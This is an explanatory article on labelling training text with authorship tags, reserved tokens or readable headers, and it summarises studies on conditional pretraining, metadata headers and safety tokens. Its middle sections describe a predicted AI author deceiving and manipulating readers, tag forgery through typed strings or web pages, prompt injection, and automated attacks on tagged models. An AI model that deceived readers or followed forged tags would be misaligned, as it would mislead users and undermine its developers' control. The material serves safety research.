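# Reserved control tokens and plain-text headers for telling a language model who wrote a text

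## What does it mean to tell a language model who wrote a text?

An authorship tag is a label given to a language model along with a document to identify who or what wrote it, such as a person, an AI system, a newspaper or a particular website. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is to follow. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers so that the pieces that actually came next get higher probabilities. To produce new text, software picks a likely next piece, appends it and runs the computation again. Chatbots work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library of model software, explains that every such model, trained for chat or not, continues a sequence.

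If developers put author labels in front of the training documents, the model can learn how text differs from one kind of author to another. Afterwards somebody can supply a label, with or without an opening sentence, and the model continues the way documents under that label tended to continue. The usual notation is p(text | tag), the probability of the text given the tag. It breaks down into one prediction per piece:

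p(text | tag) = p(piece 1 | tag) × p(piece 2 | tag, piece 1) × p(piece 3 | tag, pieces 1 and 2) × …

The tag sits in every factor, so it can influence the last word of a document as well as the first.

Developers already label training text, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes placing a readable line before each training document with its content type, language, domain and source, because such hints make the text that follows easier to predict. An older example is closer to labeling authorship. Translation researchers often enlarge their training data with machine-translated sentences. The system in *No Language Left Behind* (2022) used one special marker for sentence pairs mined from existing text and two more for the output of two different kinds of translation program. The results suggested that marking the specific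 kind of machine-made text helped the model more than only distinguishing it from natural text.

### What the label changes

Without a label, a model has to estimate the source from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, reduce this to a toy case, a training collection that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The prediction is then a weighted average:

p(next | context) = p(next | context, Wikipedia) × p(Wikipedia | context) + p(next | context, Reddit) × p(Reddit | context)

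Suppose, using invented numbers, that the word "honestly" comes next 1% of the time on Reddit and practically never on Wikipedia. After a sober opening, the model gives the text only a 5% chance of being from Reddit, so "honestly" gets a probability of 0.05%. A few chatty sentences raise the Reddit estimate to 90% and the word's probability to 0.9%, eighteen times as much. Castillo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate of the source. When the model receives the source as an input, the formula no longer includes an estimate that chatty sentences could shift.

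That is the ideal case. A real model receives the label and the text together, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the label will affect its predictions more than the text does when the two disagree.

### Tokens, ids and reserved entries

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, the token id. In a copy of OpenAI's tokenizer code that GeneNetwork hosts, "hello world" becomes the two ids 31373 and 995. Each id has its own vector, a long list of numbers learned during training, and the model computes with these vectors rather than with letters.

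Most vocabulary entries are words, parts of words or punctuation. A few are reserved tokens, which developers set aside for control purposes. Ordinary text is not supposed to produce them. One vocabulary file on Hugging Face gives the id 151643 to a marker for the end of a text and 151644 to a marker that opens a chat message. It also has entries named only "reserved special token" and a number.

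An authorship tag can use either sort of entry. Suppose the document is "The footbridge reopened on Tuesday. Repairs took three weeks."

| Tag | What stands before the document | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The ids of the document |
| Reserved tag | One reserved token that stands for "human author" | One extra id, then the ids of the document |
| Plain-text header | "Written by Ana Ruiz, staff reporter" | The ids of the header's ordinary words, then the ids of the document |

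A reserved tag has no meaning to a model until the model is trained on it. A plain-text header is made of words that appear in many other training documents, so the model already has associations with them, some perhaps unwanted.

Each reserved token has a surface string, typically a short name between angle brackets, so that people can write it in code and settings files. The string is not the token itself, and much of the security problem lies in the software that converts one into the other. *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes token counts for an OpenAI model, babbage-002. The end-of-text string counted as one token when it was given as input, the same as the real reserved token. The string that opens a chat message counted as six, so the tokenizer had split it like ordinary text.

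Chat systems also use role markers, which show whether the system, the user, the assistant or a tool is speaking. Before the model sees the messages, a serving program places them into a chat template, a fixed pattern of these markers and other text. Templates can differ even between chat models with the same base model. Hugging Face compares two such models, one with markers around each user message and the other with separate markers for user and assistant. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

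Role markers are probably the most widely used authorship tags. Just before a chatbot answers, the template typically adds the tokens that open an assistant message. Hugging Face warns that without these tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In this sense, the "assistant" is an author whose text the model continues.

### Why a human-author tag might matter for safety

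The safety motive is less obvious than the practical one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of the text its developers' data collection would pick up. On this view, a prompt works like an observation that a certain text exists, and the model predicts what probably comes next in it. They want to use such a predictor to get work that people would rarely manage unaided, and their running example is AI safety research.

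Every text has an author, and the better the text, the less likely that author is to be human. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game suggested exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly came from a computer in 2022. The growing volume of AI-written text on the internet also makes an AI author more likely, even before considering the text's quality.

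Suppose, hypothetically, that AI systems write one document in a hundred, and that a mathematical proof of a certain difficulty appears in one of every million human documents and one of every thousand AI documents. A collection of 100 million documents would then contain about 99 such proofs by people and 1,000 by AI systems. A well-calibrated predictor continuing one of these proofs should put the chance of an AI author at 91%, even though people wrote 99% of the documents.

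Hubinger and colleagues also give an example from a real model, GPT-3.5. It wrote a short essay on the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When the researchers put the words "This article was written by" directly under the title, the model filled in the name Sophia. This is weak evidence. The researchers note that additional training may have biased the model towards presenting itself as an AI, and that the same prompts gave different outputs when they tried again later.

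An AI author would be a problem because the AI that the model predicts may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. If the model is conditioned on a complete solution to AI alignment appearing next year, the most likely explanation for that document may be that a deceptive system wrote it to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if the training data contains no such system, as long as the model can represent the possibility. The model does not have to be superhuman either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice it would be unwise to take.

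A tag for human authorship is meant to stop a model from inferring that a very good text was probably written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues don't present such a tag as a finished method, but they describe two ideas that it combines. The first is to mark training text with its date and web address, set off by a special token, so that a developer can condition the model on a reliable source and also see which source the model would guess. The second, which they list as an open problem, is to find model outputs in the training data and tag them, to tell when a model is predicting another model.

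How much the tag would help depends on how accurate the labels are. If one AI document in a thousand wrongly carries the human tag, then about 1 of the AI proofs in the set of 1,099 is labelled human along with the 99 human ones, and the chance of an AI author under the tag falls to 1%. If one in ten is wrong, 100 AI proofs carry the human tag, and the chance is back at about half. A labelling error rate that would hardly matter for ordinary prose can therefore remove the tag's benefit where the stakes are highest. Hubinger and colleagues point out that metadata is only another observation, which somebody could fake or mislabel. They urge developers to commit to genuine metadata in training, but they accept counterfactual metadata in a prompt as long as false labels never enter the training set.

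Developers could instead delete all AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues find this fragile, since any AI text that slips through contradicts the lesson "never predict an AI". Tagging lets developers keep AI text in the data, which seems like an advantage now that there is so much of it. But one of their objections applies equally to both methods, since a malign system could get people to write what it wants, and those texts would be correctly tagged as human. They also expect the model to predict an AI author for work beyond anything a human society could produce, however careful the conditioning.

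The argument depends on the model, in effect, predicting an author. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible for models trained only on documents and are less sure about models later trained with human feedback, which include most chatbots. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) later reported that adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and that this worked far better than filtering out negative text about AI. This supports part of the argument, since how a model acts in the role of an AI seems to depend on how its training text portrays AIs. But the experiment didn't test authorship tags, and it suggests a different remedy, improving the AI author that the model predicts instead of steering the model away from it.

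### Who can touch the prompt

Even a tag that works perfectly in training is only as reliable as the control over who can set it. Several parties write into a model's input, and Castillo and colleagues trace many failures of current models to the fact that instructions and data arrive there in a single stream of tokens.

The developer writes the program that assembles the prompt and is the party entitled to set the tag. The developer may or may not be the company that trained the model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* distinguishes Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly lists OpenAI, developers and users. The user types messages into the finished product. The context may also include documents written by other people, such as a web page the model looks up or an email it has to summarise.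 These people have no authority in the conversation and may not know it is taking place.

AI companies already have rules for that last case. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, quotes a default rule that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs are untrusted data, and that the model must treat any instructions in them as information. The rule is aimed at prompt injection, where text inside a document passes for an instruction. It does not obviously cover forged authorship tags, because a forged tag need not contain an instruction and may only make the model continue the text as if someone else had written it.

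Imagine a research tool whose developer places a human-author tag before every answer. It can go wrong in at least three ways.

A user can set a different author by typing the AI tag into a message or writing a new byline, and may do so without hostile intent. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about careless use of predictive models, and mention a team member who asks about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity.

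A document can contain its own authorship tag. If a web page contains the AI tag and the model accepts it, everything after the tag may count as AI-written, including the answer the tool is about to give. An AI-written page could also contain the human tag.

An innocent page can also quote the tag's surface string. Hugging Face's guide to chat templates prints the role markers of several models as examples, so anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise that guide gives it those markers as input. A carelessly configured tokenizer would turn them into real reserved tokens. The comments in OpenAI's tokenizer code warn against encoding special tokens by accident because they can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. Plain-text headers have a milder form of the same problem, because bylines often appear inside ordinary documents.

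In each of these cases, whether someone other than the developer can insert the tag is a separate question from whether the model follows it. For a reserved tag, the first depends on the software around the model, and a developer can check it by looking at the ids the tokenizer produces. The second depends on training, and only experiments can settle it. A tokenizer may keep out every forged token while the model largely ignores the genuine one, or a model may follow its tag reliably, even when a stranger typed it. Anyone who can add words to the prompt can write a plain-text header, so unless the developer adds some further protection, the outcome depends entirely on which headers the model has learned to follow.

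## How does a model learn a reserved tag?

The recipe for a reserved tag is short:

1. Add an entry to the vocabulary for each tag, say one for human authors and one for AI systems, or take over two spare reserved entries.
2. Give each of the two ids a starting vector.
3. Put the matching id in front of every labelled document.
4. Train the model on the documents as usual.
5. At inference, when people use the finished model, put the id of the desired author at the start of the prompt.

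The tag gets its meaning in step 4. Write H for the human tag. On the document about the footbridge, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words that actually came next:

loss = −log p(The | H) − log p(footbridge | H, The) − log p(reopened | H, The, footbridge) − …

Training then adjusts the model, including the vector for H and the weights that process it, to reduce the loss. If documents by people differ predictably from documents by AI systems, the model can lower its loss by using the tag, and the two tags come to have different effects. If a developer assigned the labels at random, the model would have nothing to learn from them.

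The model can learn any difference that correlates with the tag, including ones the developer doesn't care about. If most of the human documents were from before 2022 and most of the AI documents from after, the human tag would partly mean "old".

A developer can also freeze a finished model and train only the vectors of a few control tokens. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes this method, with fewer than ten tokens for each category of safety rule. It takes little compute, but presumably the tokens can only draw on distinctions that the model already makes.

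### Why an unused token means nothing

Tokenizers are trained separately from models, so a vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never appear in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such under-trained tokens in two dozen open models.

Many models keep two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for scoring it as a possible next token. If a token never appears in the training text, its reading vector never affects a prediction, so it never gets a correction. It stays near its starting value, or shrinks if the developers use weight decay, which pulls all the numbers slightly towards zero at each step. The scoring vector does change, because the model scores the whole vocabulary at every step, but training only pushes it to give the unused token a low score.

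Land and Bartolo used these traces to pick out suspect tokens. They then gave each model repetitive prompts that would make it very likely to produce a normal token, and counted a suspect as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Such tokens can cause garbled output when they appear in a prompt. A developer who puts an unused reserved token before a prompt, hoping the model will treat it as "human author", should therefore expect no useful effect and possibly some garbled output.

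They also found the opposite problem. Many models had apparently been trained on reserved tokens that should not have appeared in training, such as one for masking out words. This probably happened because code and guides about language models contain the token's text, which the tokenizer converted into the reserved id. An authorship tag could acquire an unintended meaning in the same way, so developers have to guard against accidental conversion both when preparing training data and at inference.

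### Choosing the starting vector

If the tag is in the vocabulary from the beginning of training, its vector can start out random like all the others. Adding a tag to a trained model takes more care, because the model may produce the new tag where it doesn't belong. In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, Hewitt (2021) added the names Aragorn, Frodo and Lothlorien to the vocabulary of a small GPT-2 model. When asked to continue a sentence about why dogs are great, the model produced "Aragorn" five times and "Frodo" once.

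The explanation is in how a model turns scores into probabilities. Let s be the new token's score and Z the sum of exp(score) over all the old tokens. Then

p(new token) = exp(s) / (Z + exp(s))

Software often sets a new token's vector to small random noise, so its score s is close to 0 and exp(s) is close to 1. This is harmless if Z, the sum of exp(score) over the old tokens, is large. But in this model the old tokens often all had large negative scores, so Z was tiny and the new tokens got nearly all the probability. A larger GPT-2 model didn't have this problem.

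Hewitt's solution is to start the new vector at the average of the existing ones. The new token's exponentiated score then can't exceed the average of the old tokens' exponentiated scores. With n old tokens, its starting probability is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), or about 1 in 50,000 for GPT-2. This guarantee holds only until the new token appears in the input, after which Hewitt says it is hard to tell what the model will do. Averaging therefore makes the model unlikely to generate an authorship tag unprompted, but it doesn't prevent the model from misreading a tag that is in the input from the start.

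When there are several tags, averaging also has the drawback of giving them all the same vector, so nothing distinguishes them at first (*Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, 2026). Developers can add a little noise or average over a few related tokens instead. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) started a token that marks hazardous biology at the average of 14 existing special tokens in one family of models, and at the average of eight words such as "virus" and "toxin" in two others. A human-author tag could similarly start from words like "person" and "writer", though it might then inherit some of their associations.

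*SambaLingo* (2024) compared four ways of setting the starting vectors of new tokens for Hungarian, Arabic and Thai. All four gave similar results after 10 billion tokens of training, though averaging the vectors of the subwords that previously spelled each token got there faster. But a poor start can destabilize training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat markers kept random values throughout the main training run and were first used later. The smaller model still trained successfully, but the larger one had sudden spikes in its training updates, and parts of the network went dead. The developers fixed this by starting the markers at subword averages and adding a 100-step warmup that trained only the layers that hold the token vectors.

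### Good and bad tokens

In the classic experiment on learning reserved tags from the start of training, the tags mark the quality of text rather than its author. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted a model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data, and the researchers put a "good" token in front of it if the rating passed a threshold and a "bad" token otherwise. To generate text, they gave the model the good token. They call this method conditional training.

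They tried it on three tasks, with a different scorer for each. A classifier rated how toxic a sentence was, a detector flagged personal information such as email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of standard Python formatting rules. The models were small even for the time, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data.

The average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags, and scores were still falling when training ended. Deleting the worst documents also worked well and beat the tags on code style, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than the tags did. The tagged models roughly matched ordinary ones on language benchmarks but did worse on a test of writing working code.

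Korbak and colleagues' model leaked less personal information when they used tags from the start. Its leakage score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, compared with 0.0018 when they trained normally on the first half of the data and used feedback only on the second. Adding the two tokens to an already trained model caused a noticeable drop in quality over the first 100 million tokens of further training, even though they initialized the new embeddings with Hewitt's averages plus a little noise.

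The models were then tested against another language model, which wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output. It did this for ten rounds, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. The good token came before each prompt. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models' average score over all the prompts found was up to ten times better than that of ordinary models. The most effective prompt for toxicity got an average score of 0.96 against the ordinary model, and the most effective one against the tagged model got 0.16. But the attacks kept getting more successful, with no clear plateau after ten rounds. On personal information, the most effective prompt got a worse score against the tagged model than against the ordinary one (0.058 against 0.036). It was a list of email addresses, which a model tends to continue with more email addresses whatever token comes before it.

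Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability, probably because untagged text is unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged text. They also found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. This second result may not carry over to authorship tags. A mostly polite document can contain one toxic sentence, so a document-level toxicity label is often wrong about particular sentences, whereas a document with one author has the same author throughout. Repeating the tag might still help in long documents, where later text is far from the opening tag.

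Developers of much larger models adopted the idea. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training collection, notes that Google reported using control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2 but gave too little detail to reproduce the method. Korbak and colleagues report that Google tagged only a fraction of the data and got good results. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes writing toxicity labels as readable text instead, either as raw scores or as plain-language instructions. Castillo and colleagues are among those who have recently returned to conditional pretraining.

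Lee and colleagues reversed the method by marking hazardous sentences and leaving the token out when the model is in use. They first continued a model's training on marked text, then taught it to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse the same questions without it. Without the token, a model with 14 billion parameters got 17.9% on a test of hazardous biology, down from 79.2%, and lost only about five points on general knowledge. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, marking 40.5% of the sentences in the biology collection gave 0.83 and marking none gave 0.70, while marking much more or much less than 40.5% scored below the best setting. Designers of an authorship tag would similarly have to decide how it applies to edited, translated or partly AI-written text.

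### A warning inside the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put the tag inside the document instead of at its head. Whenever their classifier rated a passage as unsafe, they inserted a reserved warning token at random positions, on average one for every 20 tokens in the passage. They never inserted it into safe text.

The model thus learns to give the warning token a higher probability in unsafe text, so this probability can be used to detect unsafe text during generation. Maini and colleagues do this in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several drafts at once, extends each with likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search first checks how probable the warning token is as the next token of each extended draft, and discards the half where it is most probable. With 20 extended drafts, it would discard 10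 and then keep, say, the four most probable of the rest.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. After ordinary safety training all the models did well, with rates near zero. The differences appeared when the researchers trained them further on harmless school mathematics, which tends to wear safety training away:

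| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents plus unsafe ones rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same plus the warning token | about 8% |

So the warning token made a large difference, but most of the fall from 38.8% came from changes to the text itself. Maini and colleagues also tested how many warnings to insert, and 5% worked better than 3% or 10%.

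In another comparison, they introduced the token only during fine-tuning, the shorter training after pretraining, and the rate was about 30%. They conclude that the association has to form during pretraining, which may well be right and fits what Korbak and colleagues found. But they describe the comparison model as having had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten texts and refusals. The gap between 8% and 30% therefore probably overstates the effect of the tag's timing.

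*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) later reused the classifier with a different kind of annotation. It added a short written reflection, 53 tokens on average, to every harmful document in a large collection and to an equal amount of harmless text. Including harmless text is meant to keep the model from showing the desired character only around harmful material. Authorship tags would normally go on both classes of document too.

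A model learns p(text | tag), which is how a certain kind of author writes, from a tag at the head of a document. It also learns p(tag | text so far) if the tag is an inline warning, so it can detect when the tag applies. A search program can use this second probability to guide its search even though the prompt contains no tag.

Toxicity can be marked with either a tag at the head of the document or tokens inline, but inline tokens could defeat the purpose when marking authorship. If a warning token is scattered through all AI-written documents, a search can avoid drafts where that token is likely. But if a brilliant proof is more likely to come from an AI, the search will tend to discard brilliant proofs and keep mediocre ones. A human-author tag at the head is meant to let the model write the brilliant proofs.

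### Tags and memory

A reserved tag can also change how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as a person's birth date, birthplace and university. Because they knew exactly which facts were in the data, they could estimate how many bits of knowledge a model stored per parameter.

In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, so the same person rarely appeared twice. The junk reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two. With the token and 300 appearances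 of each fact, the model matched one trained with 100 appearances and no junk. Without the token, 300 appearances still left its capacity lower by a factor of three.

The model was never told that the token meant "reliable". Presumably, it learned to store facts that followed the token because those facts came up again, while the others never did. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address, such as wikipedia.org, placed in front of every paragraph from that site.

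A human-author tag might therefore affect what a model learns from human documents as well as its writing style. The size of the effect is hard to guess because the junk in this experiment was random and practically unlearnable, unlike most AI-written text. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead used highly repetitive junk about only a thousand people, the junk did no harm even without a tag.

### Stopping the model from writing tags itself

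Training on tagged text can teach a model to produce tags. Korbak and colleagues trained their models to predict the good and bad tokens along with the rest of the text, so the models learned to write one before each new sentence. A model given the good token at the start could then write the bad token and continue with the kind of text that follows it. If the chance of this were 5% per sentence, it would happen at least once in 64% of 20-sentence texts.

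To keep the model from writing a reserved token, the software sets that token's probability to zero before picking each next token, then scales up the other probabilities so that they again add up to one. Korbak and colleagues blocked both the good and the bad token this way for toxicity and personal information. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write the good one before each line, and deleted it afterwards.

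A model that begins under the human authorship tag could write the AI tag halfway through and continue as an AI, or end the document and open a new one under the AI tag. Blocking both tag ids during generation prevents this. A plain-text header can't be blocked in the same way, because a byline consists of ordinary words that the model needs for other purposes.

Blocking the tag doesn't change what the model has inferred, though. If the model gave the AI tag a probability of 30% before the software set it to zero, its other predictions may still lean towards an AI author. It is useful for a developer to record the original probability before blocking the tag, because it directly measures the model's guess about the source, a measurement Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get from tagged data.

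The reading is only available if the model has learned to predict tags. Lee and colleagues left their token out of the loss, so the model receives the token as input but is never trained to write it. This removes most of the risk from the model writing tags itself, but it also means the reading can't be used as an alarm.

Even with both precautions, a model can still write out a tag's text in ordinary subword tokens. This is harmless as long as no program later converts that text into the reserved token ID.

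## How does a model learn from a plain-text header?

A plain-text header needs no new vocabulary entry or starting vector. The developer only has to teach the model that the line above a document describes that document.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on sequences that each began with a readable code for the text's origin, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. Sequences were at most 512 tokens long, so they split longer documents and repeated the code at the start of each piece. When the prompt was "A knife", the model continued with screams and a spider under the Horror code and with a four-star product review under the Reviews code. Adding a rating of 1.0 after the Reviews code produced complaints about a flimsy phone case.

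Keskar and colleagues put the full URL at the start of each page in one large collection of web pages. The model then responded sensibly even to addresses that never existed. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair if the date in the address was 2007, and about Trump and May if it was 2018. These are only hand-picked examples, but they suggest that a model can learn the parts of a header separately. An authorship header could similarly combine a name, a profession and a date.

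Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to estimate where a given text came from:

p(header | text) ∝ p(text | header) × p(header)

Suppose, as an invented example, that every token of a 200-token text is 2% more probable under an "AI" header than under a "human" one. The whole text is then about 52 times as probable under the AI header. If the two kinds of author are equally common, the chance that an AI wrote the text is 98%, but if AI systems write one document in a hundred, it is 35%. Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same starting probability, because the real proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. Comparing headers this way works even if the model has never learned to write them itself, but it is fragile on short texts. Deleting the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed which forum the model ranked first.

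### Training with URLs, then without

CTRL always expects a code, which is inconvenient in a general-purpose model because most prompts don't come with one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, solved this with a method they call MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown:

1. Above each document, write "URL:", the domain name of its website (such as en.wikipedia.org) and a blank line.
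2. Train the model on header and document together, but compute the loss only on the document.
3. Continue like this for the first 90% of training.
4. For the last 10%, the cooldown, train on new documents without headers. The learning rate continues on its existing schedule.

The training loss excludes the header's tokens, so the model learns to use the header without learning to write it. Gao and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training on these tokens slightly hurt performance. They also prevented documents packed into the same training sequence from influencing each other, so each header affected only its own document.

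Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Without any header in the prompt, it averaged 56.7 over ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally on the same amount of data. Normal training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

One point is a small difference, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run on three different sets of data, and the averages stayed within 0.2 points of each other. This probably understates the noise, since the three runs shared their first 90%. The gain also appeared on two other text collections (1.1 and 0.8 points) and at three other model sizes (0.2 to 0.6 points), which is more convincing. Results on individual tests varied much more, from a gain of 5.2 points to a loss of 1.6.

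It is not clear why headers help. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did with their special token, or that it may organize its knowledge better. Random strings worked as well as the addresses, so the benefit seems to depend more on how the headers group documents than on what the words in them mean.

### Why the cooldown is necessary

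Gao and colleagues compared several ways of combining documents with and without headers. All of these scores are for prompts without a header:

| Training data | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|
| No headers | 55.7 |
| Headers on all documents | 50.3 |
| Headers on a random 90% throughout | 56.4 |
| Headers first, then 10% cooldown | 56.7 |
| Headers first, then 20% cooldown | 56.8 |
| Headers first, then 30% cooldown | 56.2 |

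The model that had always seen headers lost 5.4 points when tested without one. The effect varied widely by test. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 64.8 to 37.2, while its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell by only 1.4 points and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose by 5.8. This is probably because documents without headers were unfamiliar to the model, not because it had learned less overall. The comparison doesn't include the same model's score with a URL in the prompt, which a developer would want if the header were always going to be present.

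The model also still responds to headers after the cooldown. In a test without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA with no header, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site as the header, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. So a model can learn to work without an authorship header and still respond to one when it's supplied.

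### Headers in a large production model

The model in *Step 3.5 Flash* is far larger, with 196 billion parameters, and uses 11 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it on about 17.6 trillion tokens before moving on to more specialized data. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, they computed the loss on both the metadata line and the document. After that, they kept the line in the input but left it out of the loss. They reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the metadata by then, so training could concentrate on the text.

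Including the header line in the loss mostly teaches the model how common each kind of header is, because the line comes before the document and the model has to predict it without having seen any of the text. To learn to recognize a document's source, p(header | text), the model would need the header at the end.

*Step 3.5 Flash* describes neither a comparison with an untagged run nor a cooldown. It is good evidence that readable headers are practical at this scale, but not of how much they helped.

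### Guessing the source from a short prompt

Without a header, the model has to infer the source from the text, as in the weighted average that Castillo and colleagues use. To predict well, it must both guess the source and know how text from that source continues. Headers make it easier to learn how text from each source continues, but Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that they can make the model worse at guessing the source.

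They used artificial languages so that they could control everything about the data. A program built each text in five stages, using one of two sets of grammar rules at each stage, which gives 32 possible grammars. The header stated which rule set the program had used at none, one, three or all five stages. Half of the training texts had this header and half had blanks in its place.

Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the first few tokens of a text, with a blank header, and checked whether its continuation made a grammatical whole:

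| Stages named in training headers | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with detailed headers failed almost completely. Given 25 or more, they did about as well as the model trained without headers, or slightly better. To find out what had gone wrong, Higuchi and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. For the models with three or five stages in their headers, the classifiers did no better than chance after five tokens. These models hadn't identified the grammar yet, presumably because the header had so often supplied it.

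This happened even though half the training texts had blank headers, so including such texts doesn't always prevent the problem. But the blank headers were spread evenly through training, and Higuchi and colleagues didn't test whether a cooldown at the end would fix it.

The models' average loss on text without headers was practically the same with or without header training, even at the positions where the grammar was hardest to guess. According to Higuchi and colleagues, header training made the models worse at guessing the grammar but better at predicting text once they had guessed it, and these two effects cancelled out. It is still hard to see how the models could fail so completely on five-token prompts without a noticeable change in the loss. A developer who monitored only the loss would miss the problem.

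### Which headers help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, looked for the same pattern in real web text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and put one of three kinds of metadata between a pair of reserved tokens: the full URL, a score for educational quality, or a topic and format label. They left the space between the tokens empty for a random 10% of the data instead of using a cooldown, which lets developers test the model without a header at any point in training.

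Only the URL helped. With five worked examples in the prompt, the URL model averaged 47.8 over nine tests, against 46.7 for ordinary training, and it matched the ordinary model's final performance after 60 billion tokens. Without examples, the URL model scored 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. This fits the finding that header training helps mainly on longer prompts, though here the URL model did about as well as the ordinary one on short prompts, not much worse. Fan and colleagues also tried the MeCo recipe and got no improvement, which they think may be due to differences in data, models or tests. Headers therefore seem to improve general ability, but the benefit depends on details that researchers don't yet understand.

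A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the amount of detail in the label matters. Three levels of quality gave no improvement (46.6), but a two-digit quality score did (47.3). 576 fixed combinations of topic and format didn't help either (46.7), while free-form descriptions did (47.3). This may explain why topics worked for Gao and colleagues, who also used short free-form phrases, such as "technology leader biography". The domain name alone scored 47.2 and the rest of the URL 46.9, both below the full URL's 47.7.

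*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) is an exception to this pattern. Its headers have only 440 possible combinations of source, content type and how quickly the information goes out of date. A MeCo model trained on 8 billion more tokens with these headers averaged 53.48 without a header in the prompt, compared with 51.64 after the same amount of ordinary training. Leaving out the source label, which is the closest to authorship, lowered the average only to 53.43.

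A label that says only "human" or "AI" is about as coarse as a label can be, so it will probably not make training more efficient. That matters little if its purpose is to steer the model, and coarse labels can do that well. In their first study, Fan and colleagues amplified the effect of a header with this formula, which they applied to the model's score for each possible next token:

score = score without header + γ × (score with header − score without header)

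Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary effect of the header, and higher values exaggerate it. GPT-4o scored continuations of 50 history prompts out of ten. The model trained on topic and format labels got 5.4 without a header, 5.2 with one, and 7.2 when γ was raised to 1.5. The formula needs a sensible prediction without a header, so the untagged part of training is useful here too. But with a fashion-blog header and γ at 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of his taste in makeup. A strongly amplified "human" header might similarly produce a caricature of human writing.

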